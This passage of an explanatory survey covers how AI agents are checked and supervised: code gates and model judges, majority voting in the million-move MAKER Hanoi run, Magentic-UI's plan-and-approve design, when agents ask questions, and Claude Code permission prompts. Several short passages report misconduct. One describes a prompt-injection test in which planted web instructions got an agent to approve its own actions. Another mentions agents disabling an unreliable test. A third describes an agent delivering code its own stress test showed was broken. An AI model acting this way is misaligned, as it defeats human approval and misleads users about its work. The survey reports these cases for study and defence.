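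*PRIME* (2026) reports that its gate eliminated unsupported authorisations, but agents then stopped before finding stronger conclusions the evidence would have supported. With guidance added, one model's score for useful, supported conclusions rose from 30.1 to 45.5.

Checking against a record isn't enough either, since the auditor that broke nine answers also consulted the raw record. It was instructed to let the record override the draft, and it rewrote 82 of 120 answers. A more cautious version ran only on questions about counts and states, and kept the draft unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, repairing six and breaking four. The search dropped this version, without testing it again, when the check on notes replaced it.

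### How much a development record can show

The samples behind these choices are small. If the sufficiency gate's comparison used all six development episodes, a ten-point fall in the average is 60 points in total, which could come from a single episode. Vestrum ran only one search for each kind of task. When a search tries many checks on the same few tasks, some will look good or bad by luck.

Many of the comparisons also changed several things at once. The three versions tested on conversations differed in where they checked claims and in how often they split a question into parts. One result contradicts the table. Over whole runs on two conversations, a version with two of the dropped auditors answered 82.2% of questions correctly, compared with 80.3% for the version that Vestrum kept.

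The search's decision to keep or drop a check doesn't always show whether the check worked. The search kept a gate on first edits, but the gate had no edits to refuse in development because the agent's instructions already required the test and the statement. An analysis of the runs described the gate as harmful on one task. The search also dropped a check that compared two independent attempts, although that check had run out of budget in most trials.

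The best evidence comes from switching off the kept checks on new tasks. This lowered the score for discovering rules from 70.8 to 64.1 and accuracy on conversations from 75.1% to 73.2%. Both fell in all three repetitions, and the checks accounted for about half of Vestrum's improvement over the original system. Parashar and colleagues did not run this test for the check on notes, so nobody knows how much the 17 repairs improved later answers. GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model, wrote those notes.

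### Models propose, code awards the pass

Some requirements are too specific to a task for anyone to write a gate in advance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, have models devise the checks and let only code award a pass. Their system, from November, has six model roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Lists the agent's claims and how they depend on one another |
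| Compiler | Lists what must be true for each claim and for the finished task |
| Critic | Looks for conditions that are missing or too strict |
| Oracle | Proposes a way to check each condition |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the evidence |
| Judger | Reviews whether the evidence settles the condition |

Code then combines the results by fixed rules. A crash, a timeout or a failed review never counts towards a pass, and neither does a log entry when the condition concerns the delivered files. The compiler writes the conditions for the finished task using only the request and information about the files as they were before the agent started, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing the task as easier than it was.

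Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded runs on command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, it got credit for 30. A judge that used the same model but only scored the logs got credit for 24, and the best published result for that judge, with another model, corresponds to about 28. However, the scoring gave credit whenever a successful run ranked first, even if it tied with failed runs, so a verifier that ranked all five runs equally would get 36 out of 36. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were.

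In a second experiment, the system checked an agent's claims while it worked and returned any counterexamples.

| Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 mathematics problems) | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench (87 command-line tasks) | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (50 security tasks) | 37 | 45 |

Across the three sets, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it. Each task ran once with the verifier and once without it, and the runs with it took about ten times as long. On the first two sets, the verifier could send the agent back to work up to three times. An agent with the same extra time and no verifier might also have solved some of those 30 tasks, but the researchers didn't test that.

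The verifier sometimes caught errors that the benchmark's official tests missed. One agent wrote a routine that passed those tests for finding the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The executor tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the result violated the condition stated in the task. The agent's own stress test had reported a similar failure, but the agent delivered the routine anyway.

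Even when code awards the pass, the result depends on what the models choose to check. In one task, the agent had to find the document ranked fifth by similarity to a query. The verifier checked the answer against the agent's own incorrect ranking and passed it. A stronger model in the same roles avoided that mistake, but both models passed a database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't named.

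### Dividing the work between code and judges

Afoud and Wu recommend always running the gates, because they cost nothing, and using judges where an answer might be well formed but unsupported. Anthropic has given similar advice. Its *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) recommends clearly defined rules as the best feedback and calls a model judge "generally not a very robust method". By July 2026, its *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) listed a separate grading agent alongside tests and other code checks.

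Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes this order in production. Its agents make the same kind of change across thousands of software components. Code first checks the formatting, builds the program and runs the tests. A model judge then compares the change with the original request, mainly to catch agents that did more than they were asked, for example by disabling an unreliable test. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent recovers in half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so the number of wrong rejections is unknown.

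*Think Before You Act* (2026) estimates that judges running on commercial models cost 1.3 to 2.3 cents per task, while a small model built only for judging costs less than 0.2 cents. Larger versions of the small model did not consistently perform better. The paper suggests using code for structured facts and the small model for the context of a conversation.

The harm from false alarms is harder to limit. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier at the end of simulated retail tasks rejected 61% of the wrong runs and 17% of the correct ones. Of its rejections, 84% were right, but 60% of the runs were wrong to begin with. As with the citation checks, the share of correct rejections falls when errors are rarer, and gates make errors rarer by removing many of the bad runs before the judge sees them. Letting a judge overwrite an answer without showing evidence against it therefore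 becomes riskier as the gates and the agent improve.

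## Voting on every move of a million-step puzzle

A system can also check a step without any rule, record or judge, by running it several times and comparing the answers. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used this method to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER.

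The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks have to be moved to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then moved again to go on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves.

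In an earlier Apple study, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Later models do better. GPT-5-mini, working alone, solved 73% of a sample of Hanoi problems in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

### One move per call

In MAKER, each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model answers with a move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Each call starts afresh, so the model never sees a history of its own mistakes. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, seeing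 such a history made later errors more likely.

The program requests at least three answers to the same prompt and counts identical ones as votes. It keeps requesting answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. If *k* is 3, a count of 3–0 or 4–1 settles the move, but 3–1 does not.

Before counting votes, the program discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or break the required format. Meyerson and colleagues call these signs of confusion red flags. One long answer stated that disk 2 could be taken from underneath disk 1. It then listed three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

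### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every wrong sample gives the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*. Its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original, because the original had *k* more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins with probability

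1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The worst case is when all the wrong votes go to the same answer, since different wrong answers split the vote. The table shows the results for *p* = 0.99.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the full puzzle | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | About 0% | 1.0 |
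| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | About 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong choice 99 times less likely but adds only about one vote per move. A puzzle with 30 disks has more than a billion moves, about a thousand times as many as one with 20. With a required lead of five, the chance of a perfect run would still be 89%, at about 5.1 votes per move. The number of votes needed per move therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of moves *s*, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*.

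Voting works only if each call makes very few moves. If one call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, only about one sample in 23,000 would get every move right, and the program would need a huge number of samples to find several that matched. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### Choosing a model and running it

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often ten model configurations got randomly chosen moves wrong. They then used the formula to project the lead and cost needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The table shows seven of the ten.

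| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.2% | 3 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | None is enough | – |

GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1-mini, but it would need so many votes that the run would cost 12 times as much. The small open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost despite its higher error rate. The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini because its service was more reliable. Each model's error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

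With a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1-mini completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This fits the theory, since the formula gives a 99% chance of success at the measured error rate. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and the simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would have produced the same solution.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The program lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2, so disk 2 was on top. In the wrong samples, the model mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these samples gave the same move but different resulting positions, because one put 13 at the start of the list and the other put it at the end. The program counted them as separate answers, which split the votes that came from the same misreading.

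Code could have rejected both answers, since each position had a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check required every disk to appear exactly once but did not check their order. Omitting that check makes sense in a test of voting, but a practical system could check the rules in code first and hold a vote only among legal moves.

The formula also assumes that errors on the same move are independent. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini went through 10,000 random moves twice and got none wrong both times. But it made only about 22 errors each time, so the test could have missed a moderate overlap. In the full run, when the researchers included the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence would predict. Discarding those answers improved average accuracy slightly, but it helped more by removing some of the overlap.

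### When most samples share the error

Voting depends on the model's accuracy at each move, and a model with high average accuracy can still get a particular move wrong most of the time. If its accuracy *p* is 0.4 at one move, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten. With a required lead of three, one such move in a million would limit the whole run to a 23% chance of success, and requiring a larger lead would reduce that chance further.

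Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two rows of *n* checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt included the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle without voting, with voting that required a lead of three, and with the paper's own method, LEAD.

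| Checkers per side | Moves | No voting | Lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never the 255-move one, so length can't explain the failures. At 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got some wrong more than half the time.

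LEAD begins with a vote on the current move. If the samples disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the current move. A move can be easier when the model reaches it from an earlier position. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in half of the samples when asked for it directly, but in all of them when it started two moves earlier.

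However, LEAD accepts a unanimous first vote without looking ahead, even if every sample is wrong. With 17 checkers per side, unanimous wrong votes were so common that the researchers increased the first vote from 17 samples to 70. LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

The comparison doesn't test all of MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé left out its red flags. With 13 checkers per side, GPT-5.2's main mistake on the hardest moves they examined was adding an extra checker while copying a long row. MAKER's check that every disk appears once would catch the equivalent mistake in Hanoi. A program that counted the checkers could have discarded many of the wrong votes.

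Shared errors are also common outside puzzles. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 30 coding agents built on one company's models attempted 55 tasks. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, so a majority vote would fail on those too. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual voters would vote and gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of them, so repeating the question could hardly change the result.

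### Whether different models help

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single move with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long run. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models, so the votes are less likely to share a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé give some support for using different models, since the hard moves in Checkers Jumping largely differed between the models they tested.

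But different models also share many errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured this overlap in open models from different families. It calculated that if each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote even with unlimited voters would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, depending on the models.

*Odds Law* (2026) separates two effects of shared errors. First, they make the vote share less stable. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is only about as stable as that of ten independent ones, though a large enough vote can still reach the right answer. Second, a shared cause sometimes makes most voters wrong. Adding voters doesn't fix these cases, so the error rate can't fall below the share of cases where this happens.

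### Less regular work

The Hanoi prompt included instructions for solving the puzzle, and every move had one short correct answer. Most work that people give to agents comes without such instructions, and its steps don't have a single short answer. Cognizant itself describes MAKER as flawless execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated execution from planning, and they propose letting agents also vote on how to divide a task into parts.

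Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others solved the parts, and others voted on the proposals and solutions. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The agents had to find their own way of dividing the problem, but a product still has only one correct value. The researchers leave open whether important real problems can be divided into such small steps.

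Votes can split when a question has many correct answers. In *DIANOIA* (2026), taking five samples and choosing the most common answer raised the score on a programming benchmark by only 2 points, because correct programs can differ in their text. Running the programs against tests was a better way to choose between them.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) instead groups answers by meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. The system, from the AI company Lyzr, processes invoices, support tickets and contracts. It starts with five samples from small models by different companies and adds more, up to 13, if no group has at least 60% of the votes. The paper reports that the error rate per step fell from 5% with one model to 0.11% with five votes, and to 3.4 per million with up to 13.

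The last figure is hard to believe. It exactly matches the target of Six Sigma, the industrial quality standard in the title, and confirming it would take at least hundreds of thousands of graded steps. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't give the number graded. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different models. By its own formula for correlated errors, that correlation guarantees only an error rate below about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported rate. Patel and colleagues concede that voting fails on tasks that are ambiguous or need knowledge none of the models has.

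Grouping by meaning can also hide an error. If the traffic agent took notes on the evaluation five times, some notes might say that traffic was 12% below the forecast and others that it fell by 12%. The program might count these as one answer because they are so similar. Even with exact matching, all five samples could leave out the forecast, and the vote would be unanimous. Voting measures only whether the samples agree, so finding this mistake requires comparing the note with the evaluation.

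## Magentic-UI: planning with the user and stopping to ask

The traffic agent can't determine by voting whether its user means the charging zone or the whole city, so it has to ask or show the user its plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Microsoft Research built to study how people can take part in an agent's work. The system browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the task and assigns each step to another agent or to the user.

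### One shuttle booking, four points of contact

In the paper's example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work for the next day. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator can first ask a question. It then writes a plan in plain English, which the user can edit, as with the sub-questions in LexisNexis's Protégé. The employee supplies the right booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot. The agent starts the booking only after the employee accepts the plan.

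While the agent works, the employee can watch its browser and take control at any moment, as the employee in the example does to choose a different seat. The agent can also interrupt the employee, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. These interruptions suit visible obstacles, such as a test that blocks automated visitors. They are less useful for misunderstandings, because an agent that selects the wrong pick-up spot gets no error message.

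The third point of contact is approval. The developers label each type of action by whether the agent could undo it. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button sometimes needs it, so a model classifies each click. The employee enters the payment details and approves the booking.

The agent must not be able to operate the approval step itself. In a security test with the protections switched off, instructions planted on a web page got the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. With the protections on, none of the test's 24 attacks worked.

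Finally, the employee reviews the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle. Fixing a wrong pick-up spot at this point might mean cancelling a paid booking, whereas correcting it in the plan would have taken seconds.

### Help from a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files or running code. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a language model without tools simulated the user. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when asked, and gave its own answer if the agents produced none. In one version it was also GPT-4o, but it had a human-written solution plan for each question. In the other it was o4-mini, a stronger model, with no extra information.

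| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user who has the solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |
| With a simulated user on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |

Requests for help can't explain most of these gains. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the informed user's help would account for only 10 of the 21.6 points gained, and the stronger model's help for only 4.3 of 12.3. The rest must have come from comments on the plan or from answers that the simulated user itself gave.

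The informed simulated user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, and its solution plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers adjusted its instructions to stop it from revealing answers, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks the agents answered. That figure excludes the tasks the simulated user answered itself. A large part of the gain could therefore have come from the simulated user's access to the answers in its plans.

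A simpler explanation for the other result is that replacing the agents' model with a better one might have helped as much as letting them consult it. Magentic-UI's agents scored 42.5% when they ran on o4-mini without any user, although this was on GAIA's separate test questions.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real person can step in at any time. But a real person can also be less helpful than the simulated user, which reads every plan in full and replies at once. A person may skim the plan or be in a meeting when the agent asks a question. Simulated users are also less often wrong about what they want. In *LHAW* (2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks, the simulated user may state only facts from the original task and must never guess, whereas a person might guess or might not know what they want until they see a draft.

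Stronger agents also leave fewer errors for a user to fix. The research agent in *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) answered 70.9% of GAIA's validation questions without help.

### Twelve people supervising three tasks

The researchers also watched 12 first-time users work with Magentic-UI for an hour each. Each participant supervised three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether a family would save money by buying annual aquarium passes.

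Participants rated the system's usability at 74.6 out of 100, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it frequently. Their main complaint was that it was slow. Many edited the plan to add personal preferences, although the agent sometimes ignored the changes. Several wanted more questions when a request was vague. One said an agent recommending restaurants should ask about budget and diet. Two preferred to get several questions at once to have fewer interruptions.

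They were less keen on approving small steps. Half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments. Too many prompts can also lead people to approve by habit.

Participants checked answers less reliably than the design assumes. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that was enough. Another saw that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway. A clearer display would not have helped, because both had already noticed the problem.

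The study shows what people liked and disliked, but it had no comparison group and didn't measure whether their involvement made the results more accurate. It also can't show what happens when a question goes unanswered for hours, because every participant was at the computer throughout.

In May 2026 Microsoft released a successor to Magentic-UI that runs on small models. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, users can still take control and must still approve critical actions. The new system plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course but may give the user less of a plan to correct at the start. Microsoft also adjusted the approval points to avoid blocking useful work such as filling in forms. The announcement doesn't report how often the system now stops unnecessarily or fails to stop when it should.

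### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time the rework would take, exceeds the time lost to the interruption. Suppose the traffic agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong area, a wrong choice means 60 minutes of rework, and the user needs 5 minutes to answer. Guessing leads to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework on average, so asking saves 13 minutes. With these times, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/60, or about 8%.

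This assumes that the user's answer is always right. If the user is wrong 10% of the time, asking lowers the chance of rework from 30% to 10%. That saves 12 minutes on average and takes 5 minutes, so asking is still worthwhile. Asking stops saving time overall when the user is wrong more than about 22% of the time.

The result changes if the user is away for a long time. Suppose the whole job takes 60 minutes, a wrong guess means starting again, and the user recognises a wrong report immediately. The table shows the average time until the user has the right report.

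| What the agent does | User present | User away for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | 65 minutes | 305 minutes |
| Guesses | 78 minutes | 258 minutes |

If the user is away, an agent that guesses what they want can finish a report before they return, with a 70% chance that it is the right one, while an agent that waits will have no report. With these numbers, guessing is faster if the user will be away for more than 13 minutes.

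The agent can often do better than either option. It could send the question and continue with its best guess, so that an early answer limits the wasted work. If only two areas are plausible, it could prepare both reports and let the user choose. Neither approach works for an action that the agent can't undo, such as paying for a shuttle, where a wrong guess may be much worse than losing an hour. The calculation also makes guessing look better than it is if the user might not notice the mistake, for example that a report covers only the charging zone when they wanted the whole city.

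Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of this rule. For each possible answer, the agent estimates how good its best action would be after hearing it. It averages these values by how likely each answer is, then subtracts the value of its best action now:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of acting after that answer) − (value of acting now).

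The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden on the user, and acts when no question is worth that burden. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, the agent has no reason to ask which seat the employee prefers if the shuttle has only one left.

In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, regardless of the stakes. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, and the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, so an agent that is confident in a wrong guess will calculate that it has no reason to ask.

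Giving every question the same penalty is also a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes the agent more for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to produce a useful answer.

A user's answer helps an agent less the later it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the run. On one group of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. By 70%, the information no longer helped. According to the paper's summary, learning the goal loses nearly all its value after the 10% point, but about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30%. Information about which data to use kept some value until about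 halfway. The samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of model and task for each type of information.

When agents could choose when to ask, they asked too late for questions about the goal to help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

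### Whether agents notice what is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for missing information. They withheld three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the missing pieces. The table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

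| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

Missing one gap is enough to fail a task in this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and only 54% of the model's questions concerned a real gap. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that resolved each gap independently at the 61% rate would resolve all of them only about 15% of the time.

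Asking everything before starting would not solve this. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. A user who approved Magentic-UI's plan at the start would probably miss many such gaps too, because they become visible only during the work. Asking good questions does seem trainable. When the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for doing so, it asked better questions and solved more tasks.

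A research agent given an unclear request can produce a well-cited report on the wrong subject. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three agents research questions with details removed. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mainly about patients who were coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

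When the researchers removed all the key details, the agents asked for clarification in 0.2% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Their scores fell sharply, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a citation ledger would not have detected the problem.

Some of those failures to ask were reasonable, because a question about treating bleeding in general makes sense on its own and nobody had told the agents that details were missing. The scores measure how well the agents guessed the original question, which can differ from how well they answered the one they received.

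Agents are even less likely to ask about rules they don't know exist. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. The tasks left out the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the same system's results on the complete task.

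| Information missing | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had received answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Unsurprisingly, agents broke rules they had never seen. The important difference is in the last column. An agent that hasn't been told the goal often stops to ask, but one that hasn't been told a rule can finish the work without it, so it doesn't ask. Requiring approval before certain actions helps here because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is missing.

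The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. When information was incomplete, agents asked in 27% of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 9% to 11% with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing the model.

### Redirecting research while it runs

If the agent doesn't ask, the user can still notice a misunderstanding and correct it. *Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce system that lets users do this during a research run. The system searches and summarises in rounds, and shows its tasks in a to-do list. Users can send messages such as "focus on peer-reviewed sources" at any time.

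Magentic-UI hands over control as soon as the user intervenes, but Enterprise Deep Research queues the user's message until the current round ends, then adds, cancels or reorders tasks. Tasks from the user's messages get the highest priority (10), ahead of those from the original question (9) and those that fill gaps in the findings (7). This lets searches under way finish, but a correction may have to wait for the rest of the round. Rounds averaged about seven tool calls in the benchmark runs that Salesforce published.

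Suppose the traffic agent's user sees a task about the charging zone and writes that they meant the whole city. The system can cancel the remaining searches about the zone and start new ones. But each round builds on a running summary, which may already include the 12% figure for the zone. New searches wouldn't remove that figure, so the system would also have to check what it wrote before the message arrived.

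If several messages arrive during one round, a model condenses them into a shorter instruction, which could drop a condition the user cares about. The user could notice the omission in the to-do list if they are still watching.

Prabhakar and colleagues switched steering off in all their benchmark tests, so the system's good scores don't show whether steering helps. They also report that in internal user studies, the task completion rate was 98% and the time needed to reach insights in complex analyses fell by half, but they don't say how many people took part or what the system was compared with. Yang and Weng's ResearStudio lets users pause the agent and edit its plan or files, but it too was tested only without human intervention. To measure the benefit of steering, researchers could give people the same vague request, let only some of them redirect the agent during the run, and compare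 the accuracy of the final reports and the time each person spent.

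## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop and ask the user before it acts, whereas users of Enterprise Deep Research have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on the user's computer, so a mistake can destroy work or leak private data.

A permission prompt lets the user decide whether an action is acceptable, but it doesn't check whether the result is correct. If the traffic agent asked to run a script that multiplies 80,000 vehicles by 12%, the user would be right to approve it, but the agent's report would still be based on a misreading of the forecast.

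### What the user sees

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network. Commands it recognises as read-only, such as those that list a folder's contents, usually run without a prompt.

In Anthropic's example, the agent needs permission to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, the exact command and four options. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode (in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions), or refuse. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent until the user writes again.

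Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. For file edits, the permission ends with the session. Users can also write rules to allow an action, always ask about it or deny it. Deny rules override ask rules, which override allow rules. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation is less reliable, because auto mode can lose it when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

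Anthropic announced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making it the default in place of manual mode in August. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions, so many users now see few prompts.

### How people supervise the agent

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

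Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study was published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

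The agent also stopped on its own. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or seek approval (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

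These figures come from one company's product, which people use mainly for programming. Claude classified each task's complexity and the reason for each stop, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions people prevented. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, which often has nothing to do with safety.

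### What an approval rate can show

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts or the time period for either figure. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The rate alone can't show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are harmful. The table shows four possible reviewers.

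| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 995) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Careful but suspicious | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses the wrong requests | 0 | 30 | 97% |
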